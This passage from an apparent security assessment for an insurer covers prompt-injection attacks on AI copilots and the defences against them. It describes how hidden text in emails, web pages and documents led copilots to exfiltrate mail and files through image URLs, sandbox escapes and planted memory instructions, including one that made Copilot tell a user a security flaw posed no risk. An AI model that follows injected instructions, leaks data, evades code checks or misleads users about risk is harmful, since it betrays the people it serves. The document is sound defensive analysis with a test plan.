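A link could already fill in Copilot's question box, but the user had to press Enter. An undocumented setting removed that step. The researchers found the setting by asking Copilot why a prompt couldn't run by itself and questioning each reason in its replies. Eventually, one reply described the setting but incorrectly said it no longer worked.

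The prompt could make Copilot search any service the user had connected, such as Gmail or Google Drive, and in one test Copilot found an email containing a password. Copilot can also fetch web pages to summarise them, so the prompt instructed it to fetch an address that included the stolen text. This sent the text out without using an image, and the attack continued even if the victim closed the tab.

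A separate attack had the lasting effect. It began when the user asked Copilot to summarise a malicious web page. Hidden text on the page made Copilot save an instruction in its memory, which it uses in every later conversation. Changing the password or setting up the device again did not remove the instruction. It stayed until the user found it in the memory settings and deleted it. In one test, a saved instruction made Copilot tell the user that a security flaw posed no risk.

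Microsoft fixed CoSnitch on 18 August 2026. Varonis doesn't say whether the fix deleted instructions that Copilot had already saved, so people who used the consumer version before then should check its memory. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the work version, has had a similar problem. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes an attack on it, since patched, that combined lasting memory with data theft.

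The insurer has not bought the consumer version, but an employee could still connect a work account to it. The assessor should look for it in the list of outside applications that can access the firm's mail.

### ChatMate

Copilot writes and runs small Python programs when it needs to calculate something or process a document. It runs them in a sandbox without internet access, so that a harmful program can't send anything out. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) reports a failure of the boundary between this sandbox and its host machine, which did have internet access.

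The attacker's text was hidden in a Word document, which the victim had to upload before asking Copilot to fill in some details. Copilot had a check that refused suspicious code, but the researchers disguised their code as routine work.

Once connected through the host, a ChatMate attacker could send Copilot new prompts and read its full answers. In EchoLeak, the attacker had to decide in advance what to steal, but with ChatMate they could read one email, learn about a planned merger from it and then ask for the contract. They could reach the victim's mail, files, calendar and chats until the conversation hit its maximum length.

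The boundary between customers held, as the researchers looked for other customers' programs on the host and found none. The main fault, CVE-2026-32193, was in an Azure component that three other Microsoft products also used. Microsoft received the report on 10 February 2026, finished the repairs in mid-April and paid a bounty of $48,000. The researchers recorded their demonstration of the full attack after the repair, so it simulates the final connection to the attacker. The size of the bounty still suggests that Microsoft considered the flaw serious.

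### ReLeak

The team that found EchoLeak now works for the security company Cato Networks. On 3 December 2026 it published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents as a sequel. As in EchoLeak, each began with an email that the victim never had to open. Microsoft's protection against prompt injection failed to block any of them. The attacks differed in how the data left, as Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains:

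- Copilot put the data in an image address, and Bing passed it on to the attacker (CVE-2026-124115).
- Copilot saved a document containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's servers followed the link while processing the file (CVE-2026-124132).
- Copilot ran a program that sent the data straight out of the code sandbox (CVE-2026-78501).

The document attack is probably the hardest for a customer to notice. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. The request came from Microsoft's servers and would never have crossed the insurer's network, so the insurer's firewall could not have blocked or recorded it.

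The sandbox attack contradicted Microsoft's promise, in its documentation, that no network traffic enters or leaves the sandbox. Microsoft had fixed the sandbox only a few months earlier, after ChatMate. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio can use the same code tool, although nobody has confirmed that these agents had the flaw.

Microsoft fixed the sandbox attack on 17 September, the document attack on 11 November and the image attack on 15 November.

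### The same pattern at other vendors

Salesforce sells Agentforce, a set of AI agents that work on a company's customer records. In September 2025 the security firm Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, an attack on Agentforce that began with a public web form for sales enquiries. The attacker typed instructions into the form's description field. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent followed those instructions, collected other customers' details and put them in an image address.

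Salesforce also had a list of permitted addresses, but nobody had checked it, and one of the domains on it had expired. The researchers bought that domain for about five dollars. Salesforce then took the domain back and began enforcing a stricter list.

In October 2025, Legit Security described CamoLeak, an attack on GitHub's Copilot Chat, which answers questions about code. The attacker put text in a hidden comment on a pull request, a proposed change to a project. When a developer asked Copilot about the change, Copilot's prompt included the comment. Copilot could also read the developer's private code, including any passwords left in it.

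GitHub loads outside images through its own proxy, and only from addresses it has signed in advance, so an attacker can't get a new address containing stolen text. The researchers instead prepared a signed image address for each letter and symbol, and Copilot spelled out the secret by displaying the images in order. GitHub responded by turning off images in Copilot Chat, which removed a minor feature but completely stopped leaks by this route.

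Varonis also lists a one-click flaw called RovoBlast in the AI assistant from Atlassian, which makes workplace software.

| Case and product | How the text got in | What the user did | Data within reach | How the data left | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Asked an ordinary question | Anything in the conversation | Image, through Teams | Injection filter, link removal, list of permitted addresses |
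| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Link | Clicked it | Mail, calendar and files | Image, through Bing | Late cleaning of the answer, list of permitted addresses |
| CoSnitch, consumer Copilot | Link, or a web page for the memory attack | Clicked the link, or asked for a summary of the page | Connected mail and files, past chats | Copilot's own web fetch | The need to press Enter, separation of page text from instructions |
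| ChatMate, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Document | Uploaded it and asked for help | Mail, files, calendar and chats | The sandbox's host machine | Code check, sandbox |
| ReLeak (images), Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Asked an ordinary question | The user's work data | Image, through Bing | Injection filter, control of image requests |
| ReLeak (documents), Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Asked an ordinary question | The user's work data | Link in a saved file | Injection filter, background processing of files |
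| ReLeak (code), Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Asked an ordinary question | The user's work data | Directly from the sandbox | Injection filter, sandbox's network block |
| ForcedLeak, Salesforce Agentforce | Web form | Asked about an enquiry | Customer records | Image, from an expired domain | List of permitted addresses |
| CamoLeak, GitHub Copilot Chat | Hidden comment | Asked about a code change | Private code | Series of images, through GitHub's proxy | Image proxy |

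The data left through images in five of the nine rows, and in four of those, one of the vendor's own services fetched the images. The vendors had permitted these services because they owned them, without fully considering what the services would do with an address supplied by an attacker.

### What the repeated repairs show

Cato's researchers conclude from ReLeak that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. They have a good case, because data left through Bing both in SearchLeak, which Microsoft fixed in early June, and in an attack that Cato reported no earlier than 29 July. Taler may have identified the reason, although Microsoft has not published what it changed. SearchLeak needed three faults at once, so fixing any one of them would have stopped the attack but could have left the other two available for later attacks.

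Microsoft stresses its layers of protection. After EchoLeak, it told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed the flaw, that customers were unaffected and did not need to act, and that it was adding "defense-in-depth measures". The layers make attacks harder. The EchoLeak researchers had to get past four of them, and the ChatMate researchers never reached another customer's data. Repairs on Microsoft's servers also protect every customer at once.

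But most of these layers guard exits, and an attacker needs only one exit to be open. Suppose a copilot has five ways to send data out, and each has a 95% chance of being properly closed. If the faults are independent, the chance that all five are closed is

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%.

With ten exits it falls to 60%, even though Microsoft guards each one as well as before. Copilot has gained new exits since EchoLeak, and two of the ReLeak attacks used its ability to create files and run code. A vendor can therefore fix every flaw researchers report and still have a product that leaks as often as before, if it keeps adding features at the same pace.

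The number of disclosures is a poor measure of whether Copilot has become safer, because researchers look hardest at popular products and at vendors that pay bounties. Cato's team also had AI agents to write test cases and study Copilot's refusals, which might explain why it published three attacks in 2026 and only one main attack in 2025. A better measure would be how long a team of constant skill needs to find a working attack each year, but none of the researchers reports that. Cato, Varonis and Rubrik sell security products, so they benefit if buyers worry about copilots.

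Microsoft's repair times are easier to measure. The Decoder reports that EchoLeak took five months to fix fully. CoSnitch took about eight months and ChatMate about two. Cato sent its ReLeak reports between 29 July and 20 August, so the sandbox repair took 28 to 50 days and the Bing repair took 87 to 109. Customers were exposed throughout these periods, usually without knowing it.

The researchers' argument is more useful for the insurer's planning. Microsoft's repairs blocked particular routes by which data could leave, but strangers could still instruct Copilot by email eighteen months after EchoLeak. The insurer should expect more flaws of this kind and limit the data each could expose.

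### Whether criminals have used these attacks

ReLeak and SearchLeak were demonstrations by researchers, who reported the flaws to Microsoft and waited for fixes before publishing. Some headlines suggest that attackers used them to steal data. The headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign" to steal data from victims, and the headline of *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) presents SearchLeak similarly. If a director forwards one of these articles, the assessor can answer that the flaw was real but that the article is not evidence of a theft.

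None of the disclosures in the table documents an attack outside research. Aim Labs knew of no affected customers, Varonis found no evidence that anyone had used CoSnitch, and Cato knows of no attacks using ReLeak. But the researchers would have little chance of seeing an attack, because they can't inspect other companies' Copilot conversations.

Victims might not notice the leak. EchoLeak kept the malicious email out of Copilot's list of sources, and the browser contacted only Microsoft's own services. Varonis says that writing to Copilot's memory leaves no record that ordinary security tools would flag. Microsoft is in a better position to know than the researchers because the traffic passes through its servers, so its statement that EchoLeak affected no customers deserves more weight than their lack of evidence. Microsoft has not explained how it checked, so the insurer can ask which logs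 it searched, how far back they went, and whether they included the insurer's own account.

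## Limiting a copilot's reach and testing the limits

The insurer can't fix its vendor's copilot, but it decides which mail and files each employee can open. The copilot searches with the employee's permissions, so those decisions also limit what an attacker can take through it.

Restricting what a copilot can reach also limits accidents that involve no attacker. Suppose someone in personnel saved a salary list in a folder that all 2,000 employees could open, and nobody noticed for years. When a claims handler asks the copilot what people in her grade earn, it answers from the list without violating any permissions.

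Many security managers worry about this. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Microsoft Copilot because it might expose confidential data. CoreView, which ran the survey, sells software for managing Microsoft 365. The survey measured concern, so it doesn't show how many files people had shared too widely.

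The insurer can measure for itself how many sensitive files are open to people who don't need them. The assessor picks 200 sensitive files at random and counts the ones that are. If there are 12, the rate in the sample is 6%, and the true rate for all sensitive files is probably between 3.5% and 10%. A second sample after the access review shows whether the review worked.

### An access review

1. The office suite's administrator lists every site, folder, shared mailbox and chat group that all staff, outside guests or anyone with a link can open. The list has to expand groups within groups. A folder shared with "Claims" is open to the whole firm if someone once added "All staff" to that group.
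2. The assessor sorts the list by the harm a leak would cause. Medical reports, salaries, legal advice and stored passwords come first.
3. Each folder's owner states who needs it. If a folder has no owner, the administrator closes it and waits to see who asks.
4. The administrator removes everyone else, deletes files that the firm no longer has to keep, and changes the default for new links to named people and an expiry date. Without that last change, the problem will return within months.
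5. Some files, such as personnel investigations, have a few legitimate readers who never need the copilot's help with them. If the product allows it, the administrator excludes these from the copilot's search.
6. The assessor reviews plug-ins separately. The contract archive plug-in has its own account, so correcting employees' permissions has no effect on it. It should use each employee's own login, or an account limited to contracts that all staff may see.
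7. The assessor logs in as an ordinary claims handler and asks the copilot about salaries, illnesses and passwords. Any answer that draws on a file the handler shouldn't see sends the review back to step 1.

A review can't remove access to data that people need for their jobs. The claims manager must still be able to open thousands of claims, and an attacker who controls her copilot could reach them. The insurer therefore also depends on defences against prompt injection.

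### Making the model harder to fool

The easiest defences to deploy change only the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers so that the model can distinguish trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested spotlighting and sandwiching on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in which an agent encounters injected instructions. Against the benchmark's own fixed attacks, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve their goal) was as low as 1%. A program that searched for better attacks raised the rate above 95% for both defences. Human testers found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching.

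*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains why the two kinds of test differ so much. It covers jailbreaks, where users try to make a model break its own rules, but the reasoning also applies to injection. A fixed attack never changes, whereas an adaptive attacker reads the model's reply, learns which wording the defence catches and tries another.

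Suppose a filter catches 99 of 100 known attack emails, so the measured attack success rate is 1%. But an attacker who finds the wording that gets through can use it every time, and the success rate may then be close to 100%.

Fixed tests also go out of date. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests, and Anthropic one, because recent models score almost perfectly on them. A fixed set of attacks can also favour new models, because attacks tend to work best on the model they were developed against. A new model's low attack success rate may partly mean that people have not yet had time to develop attacks against it.

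Developers can also train the model to resist malicious instructions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to write such instructions, and trains its models to ignore them while finishing the user's task. (A system card is the report on capabilities and safety tests that a developer publishes with a model.) In OpenAI's test of instructions hidden in outside content, the share of successful attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about eighteenfold. The test also used GPT-Red, so Astra had trained against similar attacks. On an outside benchmark, the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts fell only about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%.

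### Checks outside the model

A classifier can screen text before the model acts on it, or screen actions before the software carries them out. Anthropic's products do both in "auto mode", so an attack has to get past two separate checks. In a test of browser tasks, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.08% of the time with auto mode.

Screening only the incoming text is less reliable. In a coding test, it cut the attack success rate from 7.03% to 2.09% against Opus 4.8, but only from 0.45% to 0.41% against Claude Mythos 5. Microsoft relied on such a classifier, and EchoLeak got past it, which didn't surprise Willison.

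A fixed rule that blocks outbound links and images works however the attacker words the email. It fails when the rule has a gap, as several of the Copilot disclosures showed. The insurer's own claims tool only needs to display plain text, so the insurer can switch off links and images and avoid having a list of permitted addresses to get wrong. For the office copilot, the administrator should switch off web access and outside connections that staff don't use.

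Requiring approval is useful when a copilot can send messages, share files or spend money. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, with and without a policy telling the model when to stop and ask the user. The table gives the share of tests with each bad outcome:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
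|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy prevented most of Sol's unauthorised transactions but reduced leaks much less, and it made no real difference to Astra's leaks. A model requests approval only if it identifies an action as risky, and the risk is easier to identify in a purchase than in sharing a file with one confidential paragraph. These tests covered the models' own mistakes rather than attacks, so they don't show how well the policy would work against prompt injection.

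It is safer for the surrounding software to require approval than to rely on the model to ask for it, because injected text can't make the software skip the step. The approval screen should show the real recipient and the full content, and it should appear rarely, since someone who approves forty messages a day will stop reading them. Approval doesn't help with leaks like EchoLeak, which involved no action for the user to approve.

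### Separating instructions from data

A sandbox that lets an agent send email doesn't separate legitimate messages from harmful ones. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, injected text can still make the agent send confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), checks where each piece of data came from before it lets the agent use a tool.

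*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its parts: a privileged model that plans, a quarantined model that reads untrusted text, and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the plan. Suppose the claims manager asks an assistant built this way to find the repair shop's last email about late invoices and send the agreed payment terms to the accounts team. The email contains a hidden instruction to send the terms to an outside address.

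1. The privileged model sees only the manager's request. It writes a short program: search her mail, extract the terms, look up the accounts team in the staff directory and send the message.
2. The interpreter runs the search and labels the email as outside data.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the terms. It can't use any tools, so if the hidden instruction fools it, the worst it can do is return the wrong text. Whatever it returns keeps the "outside" label.
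4. Before sending, the interpreter compares the labels with the firm's policy. The recipient's address came from the staff directory, so the message goes out.

The hidden instruction never reaches the model that writes the plan, so it can't add a recipient. If the manager had asked the assistant to reply to whatever address was in the email, that address would have had the "outside" label, and the interpreter could have blocked the message or required her approval before sending it.

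CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the content is true. The email could still make the quarantined model report payment terms of ten days when the firm had agreed to thirty, and the accounts team would receive the wrong figure. Also, if the policy lets any employee receive any file, an attacker with one employee's account can still collect data.

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo. Debenedetti and colleagues report that it completed 77% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, so adding the protection lost about one in twelve of the tasks the agent could otherwise do. Performance drops most on requests where the plan depends on what the text contains, such as "deal with whatever this email asks for", which is a kind of request people like to give office copilots.

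*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a system designed by Microsoft researchers. FIDES also labels data by how confidential it is and how far the agent can trust it. A planning model that reads untrusted text becomes untrusted itself, and the software then blocks its riskier actions. FIDES can avoid this by hiding the text from the planner. In the repair shop example, the planner would refer to the email by name and could pass it to another step without reading it.

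The researchers also tested FIDES on AgentDojo and found that it could do a wide range of tasks securely with a "modest loss in utility". Its guarantee covers only data that the agent copies from one place to another, so an agent could still reveal a diagnosis by sending a message only when a policyholder has diabetes.

The insurer can't add either design to a hosted copilot, though it can ask whether the vendor uses one. In the claims tool, it can get much of the benefit with ordinary code. That code chooses which claim to open and where to display the answer, and the model can't call any tools. The developers should keep this arrangement even if someone later proposes letting the model send letters.

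### What the 2026 tests found

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Every model was successfully attacked, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final answer, so even an employee who read that answer carefully would not have noticed the attack.

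Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the competition, has since built a benchmark from newer attacks. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a 0.2% chance that a single attempt succeeds and a 2.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts does. Anthropic measured 3.1% and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on this benchmark.

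The 2.0% for Opus 5 is not comparable with the 8.5% that OpenAI reports for Astra. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks, while OpenAI used 1,810 from a longer period. Sol's result was 20.0% in one company's card and 27.0% in the other's. Anthropic also tested its own models without extra protection, whereas OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards on.

Anthropic also ran tests against stronger attackers. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker from Gray Swan had 200 attempts at each scenario. In the browser test, professional testers' attacks had ten. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason at length before acting, first without and then with safeguards:

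| Model | Coding | Using a computer's screen | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, then 2.09% | 7.14%, then 5.11% | 31.5%, then 0.08% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, then 0.09% | 2.25%, then 1.46% | 0.93%, then 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45%, then 0.41% | 0.82%, then 0.46% | 29.7%, then 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%, then 0.18% | 0.54%, then 0.25% | 3.70%, then 0% |

A model's resistance to injection can vary by use, and newer models aren't always more resistant. Mythos 5 resisted injection well when coding, but almost a third of attempts succeeded when it used a browser without safeguards. VentureBeat reports a similar contrast for the older Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it operated a computer through its screen.

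Anthropic considers its tests harsher than real life, because a real attacker doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every try. That is true of someone who can only test attacks by emailing the insurer, but anyone can buy a subscription to a popular copilot, practise on their own account and send the insurer only the version that works. The coding test may also be milder than it looks, because Anthropic reused attacks from an attacker that had trained against earlier models and had not fully adapted to Opus 5.

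All of these tests used models in the developers' own set-ups. The insurer's copilot has different tools, filters and data, so the assessor has to test it as the insurer has configured it.

### A test plan for the insurer

The assessor first checks the vendor's rules for security testing, since the vendor may mistake a test for a real attack. The test account has the same permissions as a claims manager's account but contains only invented mail and files.

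Some of those files contain marker data, invented information that exists nowhere else, such as a policy number the insurer never issued. Each location gets a different marker, so a leaked marker shows where it came from. One marker goes in a file that the test account has no permission to open.

| Where the attack text arrives | Ordinary request that leads the copilot to it | Marker at risk |
|---|---|---|
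| Email from an outside address | What did we agree about late invoices? | Policy number in an old email |
| Document from a supplier | Summarise this document | Salary in a personnel file |
| Calendar invitation | What do I have on this week? | Name in a private chat |
| Message from a guest in a group chat | What did I miss? | Password in a note |
| Contract in the archive | Compare these two contracts | Bank account in a third contract |
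| Public web page | Find reviews of this repair shop | Diagnosis in a claim |

For each of the six entry points, the assessor writes ten different attack texts and tries each one five times, starting a new conversation each time, for a total of 300 attempts. The log should record whether the copilot retrieved the text, because an attack it never read does not test its resistance.

An attempt succeeds if a marker reaches a web server or mailbox that the assessor set up outside the firm, or if the copilot sends, shares, changes or remembers something the user didn't ask for. The assessor checks the server's log and the account's history rather than the copilot's answer, and searches for encoded forms of each marker. The log should stay open for a day because, in one of the ReLeak attacks, data left several minutes after the conversation. If the marker from the forbidden file appears anywhere,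 even in an answer to the test user, the permissions have failed.

An adaptive round follows the fixed attempts. Someone who did not set up the defences gets two days to attack the copilot, using each reply to revise the next attempt. A language model can help write variations. The assessor records how many attempts each success took and adds every successful text to the fixed set.

The assessor also gives the copilot 50 ordinary tasks with no attack present. A filter that blocks every outside email would pass all the security tests, but staff would stop using the copilot.

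The claims tool's model can't send anything, so the assessor instead hides instructions in invented medical reports and counts how often the payout figure changes.

The fixed set takes little time to run, and the assessor should repeat it whenever the vendor changes the model, adds a feature or connects a new data source. A newer model can be more vulnerable. Without safeguards, a larger share of the browser attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 than against the older Sonnet 5. Since a vendor may change the model without telling anyone, a monthly run is a sensible minimum. The assessor should also run the adaptive round after any major change, because a new model may resist all the old attack texts and still be vulnerable to a new one.

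### What the results can prove

A low success rate per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A clean test is also weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose none of the 300 attempts succeeds. The highest true rate *p* that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies

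(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1%.

The assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but only for attacks like those in the test.

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is often false. The insurer's 300 attempts use only 60 different texts, each tried five times. If a text nearly always works or nearly always fails, repeating it adds almost no information, and the effective sample size is closer to 60. With no successes in 60 attempts, the true rate could be as high as 4.9%. Testing new wordings is therefore more informative than repeating the same ones.

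Anthropic's computer-use test shows how strongly successes can cluster. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times. All of those successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. If the successes had been independent, 200 attempts at each scenario would have broken into about nine of them. The 0.54% average therefore overstates the risk in the other 13 scenarios and greatly understates it in that one, which a skilled attacker would look for.

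Attempts are also not independent when the attacker learns from each reply, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed, or when the vendor notices and blocks the attack, which makes them less likely to succeed. In the Opus 4.6 test, the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 17.8% chance of success, it would have passed that level by the eighth. In some scenarios, the attack probably kept failing however often the attacker tried.

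Testing can't show that the attack success rate is low enough for the insurer's most sensitive data. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the assessor would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a success. Even at 0.1%, an attacker who reached the copilots of all 2,000 employees would have an 86% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. The copilot should therefore have no access to medical files that staff can handle without it, however well it performs in the tests.

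## Responding to a disclosed vulnerability

However well the insurer tests its systems, researchers will go on publishing flaws in the software it uses. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* counts 17,223 new CVE records in November 2026. About 8,000 of them had a severity of 7 or higher, which is roughly 266 a day. The assessor can't read that many advisories and needs a quick way to dismiss nearly all of them. Six questions do this, starting with the cheapest to answer:

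1. Do we run it? The inventory should answer this in minutes, including for packages inside containers. The version has to match as well as the name, and so does the feature, since many flaws affect only servers with a particular option switched on.
2. Can an attacker reach it? The assessor works out who can send input to the flawed part: anyone on the internet, anyone with a gateway key, or only another program on the same machine.
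3. Is anyone exploiting it? CISA's known-exploited list is the first place to look, but it is incomplete. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers used 61 newly exploited flaws against the firm's own decoys in six months, and that CISA had listed only 12 of them.
4. Is there a fix? The maintainers' advisory normally names the first fixed version. News articles sometimes get it wrong.
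5. What do we do until the fix is in? The usual choices are to switch the feature off, block the port, or put a filter in front of the server.
6. Has someone already used it against us? An update closes the hole but doesn't remove an intruder or recover a stolen key. The engineer should copy the logs before updating, because replacing a container can delete them.

CISA's *BOD 26-04*, the US directive of June 2026, uses similar questions. It asks whether the public can reach an organisation's copy of the vulnerable software, whether the flaw is known to have been exploited, whether an attacker could automate every step, and whether success would give total or only partial control. CISA publishes its answers to the last three for every CVE, so a firm has to work out only the first. Each question has two possible answers, which makes 16 combinations. According to Tenable, which sells vulnerability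 scanners, agencies have three days to fix flaws in the most dangerous group and must also check whether attackers have already broken in. Inside Privacy quotes CISA's acting director encouraging organisations outside the federal government to do the same.

### Two scores for one flaw

SearchLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw triggered by clicking a link, shows that a score may not settle how serious a vulnerability is. Microsoft called it critical, but The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. Both scores are below 9.0, where "critical" starts on the CVSS scale. Microsoft assigns its "critical" label separately from the CVSS score.

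The two scores differ because of one answer. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists user interaction as "required", whereas the 7.5 entry in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46401 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+1* (2026) lists it as "none". The other seven answers are identical. For a flaw like this one, CVSS adds a number for how easy the attack is to a number for the damage, then rounds up to one decimal place. The first number is

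8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × *U*,

where *U* is 0.62 if the victim has to do something and 0.85 if not. The damage comes to 3.595 either way, so the scores are

2.835 + 3.595 = 6.43, rounded up to 6.5, and

3.887 + 3.595 = 7.48, rounded up to 7.5.

Microsoft's answer is correct because the victim had to click a link. But the link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so the click was less of an obstacle than a one-point difference suggests.

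NIST (2026), the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, announced in April that it would no longer routinely add its own severity score when the organisation issuing the CVE had already given one. Buyers will therefore see fewer conflicting scores. For a commercial copilot, the issuing organisation is often the vendor, so the vendor's score may be the only one.

Suppose four flaws reach the insurer's assessor on the same morning. In order of urgency, they are:

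| Flaw | CVSS | Can an attacker reach it at the insurer? | Exploitation | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42271 | 8.7 | Yes, with any gateway key | On CISA's list | Updates today and looks for intruders |
| SearchLeak | 6.5 or 7.5 | Yes, until Microsoft's fix, through any employee who clicked | None known | Searches its logs this week |
| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-33626 | 7.5 | Not in the inventory | Attempted against a decoy | Scans for forgotten copies |
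| vLLM video flaw, CVE-2026-22778 | 9.8 | No, since the insurer runs a later version and no video model | None recorded at publication | Nothing |

Sorting by score would have put the vLLM flaw first and SearchLeak last. The assessor might have spent the morning on a flaw that didn't affect the insurer while attackers could still exploit the one in its gateway.

### How fast attackers move

A flaw in the LMDeploy model server allowed server-side request forgery through image URLs. The Hacker News (2026) reported active exploitation less than 13 hours after disclosure. That figure comes from *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) by the security firm Sysdig, which observed an attack on a decoy.

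GitHub published the LMDeploy flaw on its main advisory page at 15:04 UTC on 21 April 2026, and Sysdig set up a vulnerable server soon afterwards. The first attempt to exploit it came at 03:35 the next morning, 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory. One internet address sent ten requests over eight minutes. The attacker asked for the machine's cloud credentials, tested whether the server could contact the outside world, and probed the ports where databases usually listen. Sysdig found no public exploit code at the time and thinks the advisory contained enough detail to write an exploit, since it named the file, the parameter and the missing check.

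LMDeploy's maintainers posted the advisory in their own repository on 18 April, so anyone watching it had about three and a half days to act before the recorded attack. The decoy was set up on 21 April and could not have recorded an earlier one. Sysdig counts from the later date because there is no simple way to search notices in individual repositories. The case is good evidence that attackers follow even minor AI software closely, but Sysdig reports no victims.

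VulnCheck gives a broader picture. It found 495 vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026:

| First evidence of exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day the CVE appeared | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 75 | 15% |
| 32 days to a year later | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year later | 148 | 30% |

For the first group, even a firm that patched on the day of publication could have been too late. Only defences already in place, such as closed ports and blocked outgoing traffic, would have helped. Patching within days instead of a month matters most for the second group. The other 304 flaws had been public for more than a month before the first recorded attack, so ordinary monthly updates would have dealt with most of them if a fix existed.

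The median delay between publication and evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. These figures depend on the dates in CVE records. Gooding (2026), in *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*, reports wrong publication times in most of the recent records from MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the CVE programme. An error of hours would make little difference to a median of 80 days, but it could invalidate a claim that attackers needed only twelve hours.

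VulnCheck counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products. Intruders who broke into its decoys through Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, stole credentials and installed software to mine cryptocurrency. CISA had listed neither of the Langflow flaws they used.

### More flaws, and AI on both sides

By 5 December 2026, Epoch AI's monthly counts for the year added up to about 109,300 CVEs, compared with 47,800 in all of 2025. In September, experts had projected 96,000 for the whole year, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Most of these flaws existed before anyone found them, so the increase doesn't mean that software has become worse.

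NIST can't keep up with new entries in the US vulnerability database. It analysed a record of nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, but at November's rate that many new ones arrive in about two and a half months. It has been unable to clear a backlog that began in early 2024, which Daily Security Review's *NIST Inspector General* puts at 27,000 entries. Since April, NIST has prioritised the CVEs it considers most important and moved backlogged entries published before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". Many scanners use the database's product lists to match flaws to installed software, so if an entry has no product list, they may miss the flaw even when the insurer runs the affected version. The platform engineer should therefore subscribe to the advisories in the vLLM and LiteLLM repositories. Subscribing to LMDeploy's advisories would have given its users their three-day head start.

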